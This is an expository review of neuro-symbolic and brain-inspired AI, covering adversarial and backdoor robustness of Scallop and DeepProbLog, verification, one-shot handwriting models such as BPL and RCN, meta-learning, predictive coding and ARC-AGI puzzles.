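The largest gap between the neural version and Scallop, on sums of five digits, is weak evidence about robustness because the neural version had barely learned the task. Counting among five digits is a much fairer comparison, since both versions were about 98% accurate without an attack. Under attack, accuracy fell to about 67% for the neural version and about 90% for Scallop.

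The Scallop figures for sums fit a simple explanation: the attack makes the network misread each digit independently with a probability of 2.3%, and any misreading makes the sum wrong. The attack success rate should then be 1 − 0.977ⁿ for n digits, which is 4.5% for two digits, 6.7% for three and 11.0% for five. The measured values are almost identical. If this explanation is right, the program only adds up the digit recogniser's outputs and does not protect it from attack, while the neural version does worse because its learned arithmetic can also be attacked.

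The counting task shows the same pattern. Reading a 7 as a 9 changes a sum but not the number of 3s and 4s, so fewer misreadings matter, and attacks on Scallop succeeded less often on counting than on sums of the same length. Training on the count also can't teach the network to tell a 3 from a 4, because it could swap the two throughout and still count perfectly. This is a reasoning shortcut, and Richards and colleagues do not report how often the network read individual digits correctly.

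These were not severe tests. Chen and Zhao's attack on handwritten digits allowed changes more than three times as large. Richards and colleagues also did not use AutoAttack. Scallop discards all but the most probable proofs, so a gradient-based attack has no information from the rest. Keeping only one proof at test time made almost no difference to attack success. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attack that bypassed the cut-off would be a better check.

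### Photographs, leaves, speech and dashed lines

The advantage did not carry over to the other four tasks. The attack limits differ for these tasks because some models failed completely under larger changes.

| Task | Limit | Neural, accuracy | Neural, attack success | Scallop, accuracy | Scallop, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.03 | 77.2% | 97.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 94.3–97.3% |
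| Leaves | 0.007 | 86.3% | 60.0% | 80.9–85.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Spoken words | 0.001 | 86.2% | 66.4% | 84.8–87.7% | 81.0–86.9% |
| Pathfinder | 0.03 | 72.6% | 71.3% | 72.7–73.4% | 97.1–99.0% |

For CIFAR-10, the network had to recognise 11 concepts, such as "has wheels" and "is mammal", and a table of facts then identified the class. In this table, a cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws, a deer from a horse only in having antlers, and a car from a ship only in having wheels. An attacker can therefore change the class by flipping one concept. Several concepts are also hard to see, because cats mostly hide their claws and aircraft retract their wheels. Under attack, the accuracy of all the models fell to between 2% and 4%.

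The leaf program identified 11 classes by shape, margin and texture, and the speech program identified 13 short words by their phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Both programs were easier to attack than the neural versions, even though the tasks should have suited the method better because these concepts are properties of the input itself. This is probably because an ordinary network can easily learn to go from concepts to a class, which is much simpler than adding five numbers. The program therefore replaces a step that wasn't fragile, while its network has more outputs to get right.

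In Pathfinder, the last task, the system must decide whether one of several dashed curves in a picture connects two dots. The network estimates the probability that each of 1,024 pixels is a dot and that each of 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels is connected. The program then looks for a path from one dot to the other.

Richards and colleagues plotted these outputs and found that they were unrelated to the curves. The network produced the same small circuit of connections for every picture and encoded its answer by switching one dot on or off. From this false description, the program correctly deduced whether the dots were connected. Accuracy didn't reveal the problem because it was about the same as the neural version's.

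This is good evidence that explicit concepts can help a developer find a fault that does not show in the test score. It is not enough to support a general claim about explainability, though. Richards and colleagues ranked the Scallop models as more interpretable because such models have intermediate symbols, without measuring whether the models were easier to understand.

The evidence that the shortcut made the model easier to attack is weaker. Attacks succeeded 97% to 99% of the time against the Scallop versions and 71% against the neural one, plausibly because an attacker can easily flip one artificial dot. But the neural version may also have had a shortcut, in a form nobody could plot. The speech programs were also about 15 to 20 points easier to attack than their neural counterpart, without any reported shortcut. Comparing two Scallop models, one with the shortcut and one without, would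 show whether the shortcut made the difference.

Digit sums are a favourable case because the totals reveal a lot about the digits. If two digits add up to 0, both must be 0. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe a small change that removes this advantage. Each training example consists of three images, and the only information given is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can then read every image as 0 and always satisfy the rule.

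### Learning from less data

Richards and colleagues also trained the models on 5%, 10% and 25% of the data. The table shows accuracy at 5% and 25%, with three images in each digit task.

| Task | Neural, 5% of data | Scallop, 5% | Neural, 25% | Scallop, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 3 digits | 17.8% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 96.4% |
| 3s and 4s among 3 digits | 93.0% | 95.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.1% | 30.1% | 58.8% | 51.6% |
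| Spoken words | 44.6% | 42.1% | 75.6% | 74.8% |

The advantage was very large for sums, small for counts and absent elsewhere. Richards and colleagues attribute the result on sums to class imbalance. If all digits are equally common, a sum of 13 occurs in 75 of every 1,000 examples but a sum of 0 in only one. The neural version treats each sum as a separate class, so it has few examples of some sums. The Scallop version only has to learn ten digits, each of which makes up a tenth of the images, because the addition is built in. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common and there is no arithmetic to build in, the concepts only made the task harder.

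None of this is few-shot learning. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even 5% of them is 2,500 photographs.

Li and colleagues had reported an even larger saving on a simple version of Pac-Man, in which a player has to reach a flag on a 5 × 5 grid without meeting a ghost. A Scallop program won 99.4% of its games after 50 practice games, while an ordinary network won 84.9% after 50,000. The Scallop program already contained the rules of movement and a method for finding a safe path, so its network only had to learn what a flag and a ghost look like. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary network had no access to this knowledge. The result therefore shows how much less practice a program can need when people give it correct rules they already know.

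Even then, how much data the rules save depends on how the system learns through them. Li and colleagues also compared Scallop with three earlier methods that, like it, combined neural networks with symbolic reasoning, on the task of working out handwritten formulas of up to seven symbols. With a quarter of the data, Scallop's accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 93.0%, and the best earlier method did equally well. Another fell from 71.7% to 5.1%, and the third never got above 4%. If the network guesses wrongly early on, a wrong final answer doesn't show which symbol it misread, and some methods handle this much better than others.

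In November 2026, after a workshop of researchers in the field, Marra and colleagues still called the idea that rules reduce the need for data a "research hypothesis". That seems about right. The evidence is strong for tasks where people know an exact procedure that the network would otherwise have to learn, but these are also the tasks that are easiest to write a program for.

### Backdoors and reachable answers

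The attacks described so far altered images after training. Corallo and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who supplies some of the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to 10% of the images and replaces their correct answers with a target answer of the attacker's choice.

They compared DeepProbLog with a neural model that used the same image network. In the arithmetic tasks, each input was a handwritten digit and an ordinary number from 0 to 9, and the attacker could alter only the handwritten digit. The triggers were a small patch, a slight warping of the image, a faint reflection and a change to the image's frequencies. The frequency trigger failed against both models in the arithmetic tasks, so the results below exclude it.

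DeepProbLog's image network never sees the second number. Once it has learned to read the trigger as a particular digit, it reads it that way whatever the other number is. Corallo and colleagues use this to define the reachability of a target t:

R(t) = max over z of Pr_c[ K(z, c) = t ].

Here z is the digit the network reads, c is the trusted number, and K(z, c) is the answer the program computes. Reachability is the largest share of inputs for which the attacker can get the target answer by making the trigger imitate one digit. If the trigger always produces the same reading, attack success cannot exceed reachability.

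In multiplication, a target of 0 has a reachability of 1, because if the network reads the trigger as 0, the product is 0 for every c. A target of 13 has a reachability of 0, because 13 is prime and larger than 9, so no two digits multiply to give it. For a target of 24, the network can read the trigger as 3, 4, 6 or 8, but each of these works with only one value of c. For example, 8 works only when c is 3. If all ten values of c are equally common, the reachability is 0.1.

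| Target product | Reachability | Attack success, neural | Attack success, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 93–100% | 91–100% |
| 13 | 0.0 | 60–89% | 0% |
| 24 | 0.1 | 80–90% | 7–10% |

The ranges cover the three working triggers. Attack success is the share of inputs that the model handled correctly before the trigger was added and that produced the target afterwards. The neural model was vulnerable to all three targets because its final layers receive both the trigger and the second number, so they can learn to output 24 whatever the second number is. Addition is safer than multiplication because, for any target sum and any reading of the trigger, at most one value of c gives that sum. Every target therefore has a reachability of about 0.1, and no attack on DeepProbLog had a success rate much above 10%.

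A breakdown by the second number, c, confirms the mechanism. With 24 as the target, the attack succeeded only when c was 3, 4, 6 or 8, with success rates of 14%, 33%, 37% and 14% respectively. These add up to roughly 100%, as expected if the trigger was nearly always read as one of those four digits and which digit varied between runs.

Looser rules gave less protection. In another task, the model named an item of clothing that had to go with a second, trusted item. Attacks succeeded about 80% of the time when they targeted bags or trousers, which go with nine of the ten items, and 55% to 59% of the time when they targeted T-shirts or ankle boots, which go with fewer. These figures again leave out the frequency trigger, whose results varied a lot between runs.

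The driving task had no trusted input. As in the earlier driving experiments, the network recognised 21 concepts and the rules did not allow "forward" and "stop" together. Every attack targeting "forward and stop" failed completely against DeepProbLog, while the patch attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against the neural model.

"Forward" alone is an ordinary answer that the rules allow whenever the concepts describe a clear road. Since all the concepts come from the image with the trigger, the attacker only has to make the network output concepts describing a clear road. The patch did this 97.3% of the time, almost as often as it succeeded against the neural model (97.9%). The rules therefore stop a contradictory command, which simpler software could also catch, but allow the more dangerous command to drive on at a red light.

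Corallo and colleagues also tried attacks that aimed for any wrong answer rather than a particular one. They labelled each poisoned example with the next answer up, so 5 + 8 became 14 instead of 13. A network can learn this without breaking any rule by reading every triggered digit as one higher, except 9, which has no higher digit. The three working triggers succeeded 83% to 93% of the time against DeepProbLog. On the driving task, DeepProbLog had no consistent advantage over the neural model under the same attack either.

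Multiplication looked much safer, with attack success rates between 1% and 52%, but probably only because the target answers were poorly chosen. For 5 × 8, the target was 41, a prime that no two digits can produce. An attacker who wanted any wrong answer could make the model classify the trigger as 0, which the targeted attacks had already done more than 90% of the time.

The image network learned the trigger even when the attack failed. Corallo and colleagues plotted its internal features and found a separate cluster for triggered images when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, a lower rate than in the neural model. The backdoor therefore remains, and the rules only block some of its effects. A developer who later reused the network with other rules would inherit the backdoor, much as the ambulance inherited the swapped concepts.

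Reachability is still useful, because a defender can calculate it from the rules and the trusted inputs before training anything. It also points to a remedy that Corallo and colleagues suggest, which is to add trusted information to tasks that rely on a single image. For a car, this might be a map or a radio signal from the traffic light. The remedy works only if the attacker can't tamper with that information. If the attacker could put triggers on both factors in the multiplication task, 24 would be as easy to reach as 0.

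### Proofs for the complete system

Formal verification can prove limits on what any attack of a given size can do. The work on certified robustness described earlier did this for Markov logic networks and smoothed classifiers, and *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) did it for systems like DeepProbLog.

Their method first converts the rules into a circuit that contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications. It then attaches this circuit to the neural network and passes the combined system to an existing verification tool. The tool starts with the range of values that each pixel may take and calculates a range for each later value, up to the final probability.

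In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses between accelerating and braking. The rules require the car to brake for a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The probability that the outputs satisfy the rules is

p = (1 − p_car)(1 − p_red) · p_accelerate + p_brake.

Suppose that, over all permitted changes to the image, p_car stays between 0.7 and 0.9, p_red between 0.5 and 0.7, p_accelerate between 0.2 and 0.4, and p_brake between 0.6 and 0.8. Then p is at least 0.1 · 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.606. Since this is above 0.5, no permitted change can make the system break the rules by this measure. The true minimum is slightly higher, at 0.612, because p_accelerate and p_brake must add up to 1 and so cannot both take their lowest values.

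Exact bounds are much harder to compute. The extremes occur when each network output is at one end of its range, so with n outputs there can be 2ⁿ combinations to check. Manginas and colleagues proved that the problem is at least as hard as a class of problems believed to be well beyond efficient computation. On sums of five digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.01, the exact method could not verify any examples in 72 hours. With changes of up to 0.001, it finished and verified 78.3% of the sums. The approximate method verified almost as many, 76.7%.

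The approximate method verified 90.6% of sums of two digits, 86.1% of three and 81.2% of four. These rates are close to 0.95ⁿ for n digits, the same pattern as in the attacks on Scallop. The guarantee weakens with each digit the network has to read, and the addition itself has no effect on it.

On real dashcam images, the method verified 96.8% of examples for pixel changes of up to 0.00001, 82.6% at 0.0001 and none at 0.001. The usual limit of 8/255 is about 30 times larger than 0.001. So far, the guarantees cover only changes far smaller than a single step of brightness. A failure to verify does not mean that an attack exists, because the bounds may be too loose, and Manginas and colleagues expect much better results from networks trained to be easy to verify.

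The property can also hold when both networks are wrong, because the proof covers only their outputs, as with the swapped ambulance. If an attack makes the first network miss a red light and the second one accelerate, the outputs agree, so the formula gives a probability of 1 even though the car drives through the light.

### How rarely researchers test robustness

DeepProbLog dates from 2018. Corallo and colleagues describe their September 2026 study as the first systematic test of backdoors in neuro-symbolic systems. They report that people often assume such systems are robust by design, though most of the evidence concerns noise and changes in the data rather than deliberate attacks.

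Systematic reviews support the same conclusion. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker searched papers from leading AI conferences in 2021 and 2022 for neuro-symbolic work on privacy, fairness, safety or interpretability. All but two of the papers they selected were about interpretability. Richards and colleagues cite this review as a sign that researchers neglect other kinds of assurance. It does show how little attention safety, fairness and privacy received, but it can't show that robustness was neglected, because Michel--Delétie and Sarker deliberately excluded papers that were mainly about robustness.

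A more optimistic review, *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024), describes great potential in using the symbolic part of a system to test the neural part. The backdoor results suggest that this would work when the network's error breaks a rule. A rule that forbids "forward and stop" will expose a network that outputs both, but not one that outputs a clear road whenever a patch is present.

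The existing studies are also hard to compare. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey organised by task, lists inconsistent benchmarks and the lack of common grounds for comparison among the main reasons it was written. Richards and colleagues measured the share of accuracy lost, Corallo and colleagues the share of inputs that reached a target, and Manginas and colleagues the share of inputs with a proof. These figures are not comparable even on handwritten digits, and none comes from AutoAttack.

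## Handwritten characters from a single example

The rules in the digit experiments reduced the amount of training data needed, but the networks still trained on thousands of images. People who see a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet can usually recognise it in another person's handwriting, copy it, and make up a new character that would fit the same alphabet. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, built a model to do all three. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), starts with explicit knowledge of how people write and treats each character as a small program for moving a pen.

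### A character as a program

The smallest unit of a program is a sub-stroke, a simple movement between two short pauses. One or more sub-strokes form a stroke, which lasts from when the pen touches the paper until it lifts. A relation specifies whether each stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or at a position independent of earlier strokes. A program for "T" might draw a horizontal bar and then a downward line that begins halfway along the bar.

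A program ψ with κ strokes S and relations R has the probability

P(ψ) = P(κ) · ∏ᵢ P(Sᵢ) · P(Rᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁).

BPL estimates these probabilities from other alphabets. For example, about 50% of strokes begin along an earlier stroke, and 11% begin at the end of one.

Running the program produces a drawing. Each run slightly varies the shapes, sizes and positions of the strokes, and θ stands for all these details together. A model of ink then turns the drawing into an image I of 105 by 105 black or white pixels. For M images of the same character, the joint probability is

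P(ψ) · ∏ₘ P(θₘ | ψ) · P(Iₘ | θₘ).

P(ψ) measures how plausible the character is, P(θ | ψ) measures how natural the variation between drawings is, and P(I | θ) measures how well the strokes match the pixels. BPL has already learned from other characters how much handwriting varies, so it only has to infer the program from the single image.

### How BPL fits one image and scores another

The image doesn't show how the pen moved, so BPL has to infer it. It first thins the lines to one pixel wide, leaving a skeleton of paths and junctions. A simulated pen then follows a random path over the skeleton until it has covered every line, and BPL repeats this to collect up to 150 candidate drawings. At a junction, the probability of each move is proportional to exp(−λα), where α is the angle of the turn in degrees. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees and going back over a line as 90. With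 λ = 0.05, the pen is about nine times as likely to carry straight on as to lift.

BPL splits the candidates into sub-strokes, keeps the five most promising programs and adjusts them to fit the pixels more closely. To judge whether a new image shows the same character, it leaves the programs as they are and changes only the details of the drawing. The score is roughly

P(I_new | I_old) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ · max over θ of P(I_new | θ) · P(θ | ψᵢ),

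where the weight wᵢ reflects how well program i explains the first image. A "T" with a longer bar still scores well, because people often vary the length of a stroke. A "Γ" scores badly, because the downward line would have to slide all the way to the end of the bar. In an example from the paper, the logarithm of the score was −646 for the matching character and −1,276 and −1,794 for two others. BPL also does the comparison in reverse, fitting programs for the new image to the old one, because Lake and colleagues found in pilot tests that using both directions worked better.

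### The Omniglot tests

Lake and colleagues tested BPL on Omniglot, a dataset they had collected. It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, some in everyday use, such as Hebrew and Korean, and others from television shows and video games. Online workers copied the printed characters with a mouse or trackpad, and the dataset includes each drawing's movements as well as the finished image. Thirty of the alphabets, with 964 characters, form a background set from which a model can learn about handwriting in general. The test characters came from ten of the remaining alphabets.

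In each of the 400 test questions, a person or model saw one new character and had to pick its match from 20 characters in the same alphabet drawn by somebody else. Forty people answered ten questions each. The table shows error rates for models trained on all 30 background alphabets or on only five.

| | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% | – |
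| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Hierarchical Deep model | 34.8% | – |
| Direct comparison of the two images | 38.8% | – |

A Siamese network learns to classify whether two images show the same character. This network's designers also trained it on distorted copies of the images and tuned it on ten more alphabets. The Hierarchical Deep model is an earlier generative network designed to learn from few examples.

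BPL beat people by about five questions out of 400, and the people answered quickly with no reward for accuracy. The result supports the claim that BPL does about as well as people, but not that it does better.

Lake and colleagues assessed the creative tasks with a "visual Turing test", in which judges saw drawings by people beside drawings by BPL and had to say which came from the machine. Guessing would give 50% correct. When the task was to redraw a given character, judges were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than guessing. When judges watched films of the characters being drawn, they were right 59% of the time. This rose to 71% when BPL used random stroke orders and directions, so BPL had learned something about how people move a pen as well as how their finished characters look.

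When the task was to invent characters in the style of an alphabet, about half of the 35 judges could see a consistent difference between the two sets of drawings. Eight were reliably right about which set was which, and 10 were reliably wrong. The average accuracy of 49%, though close to chance, therefore doesn't show that the drawings were indistinguishable. The result was clearer for characters invented with no alphabet to imitate, where judges averaged 51% and only 2 of 25 were reliably right.

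### What BPL learned and what its designers built in

Lake and colleagues built into BPL the idea that characters consist of strokes and sub-strokes, along with the four kinds of relation, the type of curve and the general form of the ink model. From the recordings, BPL learned a library of 1,250 typical movements, which movements tend to follow each other, where strokes usually begin, and how much two drawings of the same character differ. When BPL learned from only five alphabets, the library shrank to 350 movements, but the error rate rose by less than a percentage point. Much of BPL's accuracy therefore seems to come from the built-in structure.

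The comparison with the networks was not quite even, because BPL learned from pen recordings and the networks only from images. The recordings alone don't seem to explain the gap, because a control version of BPL that also learned from them, but had to draw every character as one continuous stroke, had an error rate of 14.0%, no better than the ordinary network's. Another control, meant to test BPL without learned knowledge of how drawings vary, is less informative. Lake and colleagues set the variation to three times its normal value, so the resulting error rate of 11.0% shows that a badly wrong value does harm, but not how much BPL gains from learning the right one.

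A BPL program is also a readable explanation, since it lists the strokes that the model used to match two characters. The part-based bird classifiers offered something similar, but BPL also describes how its parts produced the image. This description ties BPL to handwriting, because photographs of birds and medical images of knee joints are not made of pen strokes. Lake and colleagues suggest extending the approach to gestures, dance moves and spoken words, which people also produce as sequences of movements. Even for handwriting, BPL does not represent symmetry, parallel lines or optional parts such as the crossbar that some people add to a 7.

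### A vision model based on the cortex

The Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) makes more general assumptions about objects than BPL does, and its designers took these from research on the visual cortex. George and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious presented it in 2017 in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. Like BPL, RCN models how an image is generated and recognises objects by looking for the most probable explanation of the pixels.

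RCN copies the organisation of the cortex, whereas VOneNet copied measurements of individual neurons. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) explain that they looked for features of the brain that also match a regularity in the world and help with computation. For example, some columns of cells in V1 respond mainly to surfaces and others mainly to contours. An object's shape and appearance can also vary separately in the world, and people recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one. A model that stores shape and appearance separately does not have to learn every combination of the two.

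RCN builds contours in levels, for example by combining line segments into corners and corners into a square. Each part may shift slightly, which lets the model recognise distorted shapes. Lateral connections between neighbouring parts keep these shifts consistent so that the outline does not break apart. A separate layer represents surfaces, and its neighbouring patches must look the same unless a contour runs between them.

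Feedback connections help RCN choose between competing explanations of an image. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025), in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, illustrate this with three features and three pixels. Feature A turns on the first two pixels, C turns on the last two, and B turns on all three. If all three pixels are on, every feature looks plausible at first. Suppose each feature is independently present with probability 0.1. Then B alone has probability 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.081, while A and C without B have probability 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.009. B alone is nine times as probable, so the messages that RCN passes back down reduce the support for A and C. In the same way, RCN can reject an "m" when "un" explains the whole image better. However, the messages travel in loops and are not guaranteed to settle on the best explanation.

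### CAPTCHAs, hidden letters and noise

Websites use CAPTCHAs, images of distorted text, to tell people from programs. In Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), a single RCN model solved 66.6% of images from reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. A CAPTCHA scheme counts as ineffective once a program can solve 1% of its images. RCN achieved the reCAPTCHA result with five training examples per character, according to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*.

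A convolutional network was more accurate, scoring 89.9% after training on 2.3 million images, according to a news report on GI-Radar, although RCN reached up to 90% when Vicarious tuned it to one style. RCN's advantage was that it needed much less data. The network's training set was 50,000 times larger, according to a passage from the 2017 paper quoted by Simanaitis Says (2017). On a benchmark of text in photographs, RCN outperformed deep networks while using 300 times less training data.

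The network also failed when the spacing between letters changed slightly, while RCN continued to work. This is a fair comparison of what the two had learned. A developer could probably correct that particular fault by varying the spacing in the training images, but RCN handled the change without anyone having to anticipate it.

George and colleagues also tested RCN and the convolutional network on digits with types of noise that neither had seen in training, and the convolutional network's performance dropped much more. They found that reasoning about which object is in front improved recognition when objects overlapped. Their 2025 study compares two versions of digits and other objects, one with parts hidden behind something and one with the same parts erased. The erased versions are harder for both people and RCN to recognise, although the visible parts are identical.

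An erased part counts as evidence against an object, but a hidden part counts as unknown. Suppose a letter has four parts, and each adds 2 to its score if it is visible and subtracts 2 if it is erased. With two parts erased, the score is 4 − 4 = 0. If another object hides those two parts instead, they add nothing, so the score is 4. This would be useful when an ordinary object covers part of a road sign, but an attacker's sticker could also imitate contours that support a wrong answer.

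None of these tests is an adaptive attack. CAPTCHA designers made these distortions to defeat machines, but before they knew about RCN. There seems to be no published attack aimed at RCN itself, so its robust accuracy is unknown. A good test would have to account for RCN's looping messages, which could mask gradients. BPL's five tasks did not include an attacker either. Its thinning step would be an obvious target, since even in normal images it creates false junctions that BPL's designers had to clean up.

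### Networks that practise learning

The main alternative to built-in knowledge is meta-learning, in which a network trains on thousands of small learning problems. Each problem might contain one example of each of 20 characters and some new drawings to classify. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at this kind of problem, not just at recognising the characters it has trained on.

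A prototypical network, for instance, turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x). Given a single example x_k of each character k, it computes

P(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), f(x_k))) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), f(xⱼ))),

where d is the distance between two lists. If the new drawing is at a distance of 1 from one character and 3 from the only other, the first gets a probability of about 0.88. Nothing in the formula refers to pens or strokes.

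Such networks soon reported low error rates on Omniglot, but usually on easier versions of the test. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), a review three years after the original work, identifies two main changes. Researchers asked their networks to tell apart characters from different alphabets, which look less alike than characters from the same alphabet, and they quadrupled the number of training characters by counting rotated copies as new ones. The table gives error rates from the review.

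| System | Original test, 30 alphabets | Original test, 5 alphabets | Original test, rotated copies added | Easier test, 40 alphabets and rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| RCN | 7.3% | – | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Variational homoencoder | 18.7% | – | – | 4.8% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The variational homoencoder is a generative network, and the attentive recurrent comparator alternates between two images before classifying them as a match or not. The prototypical network did no better than the ordinary network of 2015 when trained on the same characters, and its error rate more than doubled when it was trained on only five alphabets. Lake and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, largely with the software's default settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

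The comparator's 1.5% error rate is the best result on the original questions, lower than the rates for both BPL and people. The comparator needed rotated characters and randomly distorted images to reach it. Lake and colleagues object that people don't learn this way, since most learn to read and write only one or a few alphabets. That is a good objection to the comparator as a model of human learning, but it matters much less to an engineer, who can rotate images with almost no effort and doesn't have to write a theory of handwriting first.

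Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the comparator can only determine whether two images match, whereas BPL uses one representation to recognise, draw and invent characters. As of the 2019 review, no other model had attempted all five tasks. RCN could classify characters and draw new examples, but its drawings varied too little. Other generative networks often varied a character too much or produced strokes that ran together. According to the review, networks would probably improve if they learned from the pen recordings, which were re-released with the review in a more convenient form.

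### Training a network on a Bayesian model's knowledge

Built-in knowledge and practice can be combined by using the knowledge to generate the practice problems. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried this with language instead of handwriting in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They wrote a Bayesian model that makes some patterns more probable than others, and used it to generate many small artificial languages. They then trained a network to learn one language after another, adjusting its starting weights until it could learn a new one quickly.

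The trained network could learn new formal patterns from few examples, much as the Bayesian model does. It could also learn aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences, which such Bayesian models usually can't do because the calculations become too large. This weakens the argument that a system must reason with explicit knowledge to benefit from it. People still had to write the knowledge down to generate the languages, but the finished network has no program that anyone could read. This may be worthwhile for few-shot learning, but it loses the explanation that BPL provides.

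The same idea should in principle work for handwriting, using characters generated by BPL to train a network. A network trained this way would also share BPL's limitations, such as its failure to represent symmetry. Large pre-trained models, by contrast, acquire their ability to learn from examples without a hand-built model of the task.

### Predictive coding

Brain-inspired systems can also change how a network learns, whatever knowledge it has. Mumuni and Mumuni list predictive coding among the main brain-inspired routes to robustness and few-shot learning. Predictive coding replaces backpropagation, the standard method, which calculates an error at the output and works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and each weight changes according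 to an error right beside it.

If x_l is the activity of layer l, W_l are the weights leading into it and f is the layer's usual arithmetic, the total error is

E = ½ Σ_l ‖x_l − f(W_l x_{l−1})‖².

During training, the procedure fixes the input and the correct output, adjusts the activity of the layers in between to minimise E, and only then changes the weights. For example, a chain might have one input, one hidden unit and one output, with both weights equal to 1. If the input is 1, the network outputs 1, but the correct output is 3. Backpropagation leaves the hidden unit at 1 and passes the output error of 2 backwards. Predictive coding moves the hidden unit to 2, halfway between 1, the value predicted from the input, and 3, the value that would give the correct output. This leaves an error of 1 on each side, and the procedure updates each weight using only the error next to it.

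Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, found that networks whose activity settles before their weights change can do better than backpropagation when examples are few or arrive one at a time. They suggest that settling first reduces how much new learning disrupts what the network already knows. Their evidence comes from small networks and simple data, and "few examples" here means a smaller training set, which is much easier to learn from than Omniglot's single image.

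Predictive coding is also a theory of perception in which the brain subtracts its predictions from incoming signals. George and colleagues consider the usual versions too restrictive for vision because they represent a belief as one best guess with some spread around it. A reader unsure whether a shape is "m" or "un" has two separate guesses, and their average is not a letter. RCN can keep both alternatives until the rest of the image favours one. It also combines predictions with the evidence instead of subtracting them, so its results do not support predictive coding as a learning rule.

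The main obstacle has been scaling to larger networks. Repeated settling adds computation for every example, and errors tend to fade or grow as they pass through many layers. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti and colleagues, 2024) found that predictive coding could match backpropagation on small convolutional networks but fell behind on deeper ones. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti and colleagues trained networks of more than 100 layers, though on simple image-classification tasks. They aimed to make very deep networks trainable and did not test whether such networks need fewer examples.

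## Puzzles from a few examples

Bayesian Program Learning could learn a character from one drawing because its designers knew that every test would involve handwriting. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to make that kind of preparation much harder. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. Within a puzzle, one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, but finding it requires only everyday ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

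In this invented example, each digit stands for a colour, 0 is black and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 | 0 0 2 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 2 |
| Example 2 | 3 0 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 / 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 |
| Test | 4 4 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 | ? |

The first example fits either mirroring the grid or rotating it by half a turn. Rotation would change the second input into 0 0 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 0 3, which doesn't match the second output, so the rule is to mirror the grid. The answer to the test is 0 4 4 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, the rules often combine several steps, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. A solver usually gets two attempts.

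ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The best systems in the first big contest, in 2020, mostly searched through combinations of ready-made grid operations, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Progress after that was slow, and the top score was still only 33% four years later.

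### A slow module and a fast one

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, presented a brain-inspired network (HRM) that attracted millions of views online in June 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters, while some language models have hundreds of billions. Its design follows the idea that the brain processes information at several levels, some of which change more slowly than others.

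HRM has a fast module L and a slow module H, each with its own internal state. If x is the input grid in numerical form, one round of processing repeats

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

a few times and then updates the slow state once:

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).

The fast module works out details under a plan that stays fixed for a while, and the slow module then revises the plan. In the standard setting, L runs twice before each update of H, and this cycle runs twice, for six updates in total. HRM then outputs a complete grid and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it runs another burst of six updates from where it left off, up to a total of 16 bursts.

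During training, HRM gets one input grid at a time, with a code that identifies the puzzle, and learns which transformation goes with that code. It never receives a puzzle's examples together with the grid it has to solve. For the mirror puzzle, the two example pairs would become training data, along with up to 1,000 altered versions made by turning, flipping and recolouring the grids. After training, HRM predicts an output for each altered version of the test grid, undoes the alterations and returns the most common answer.

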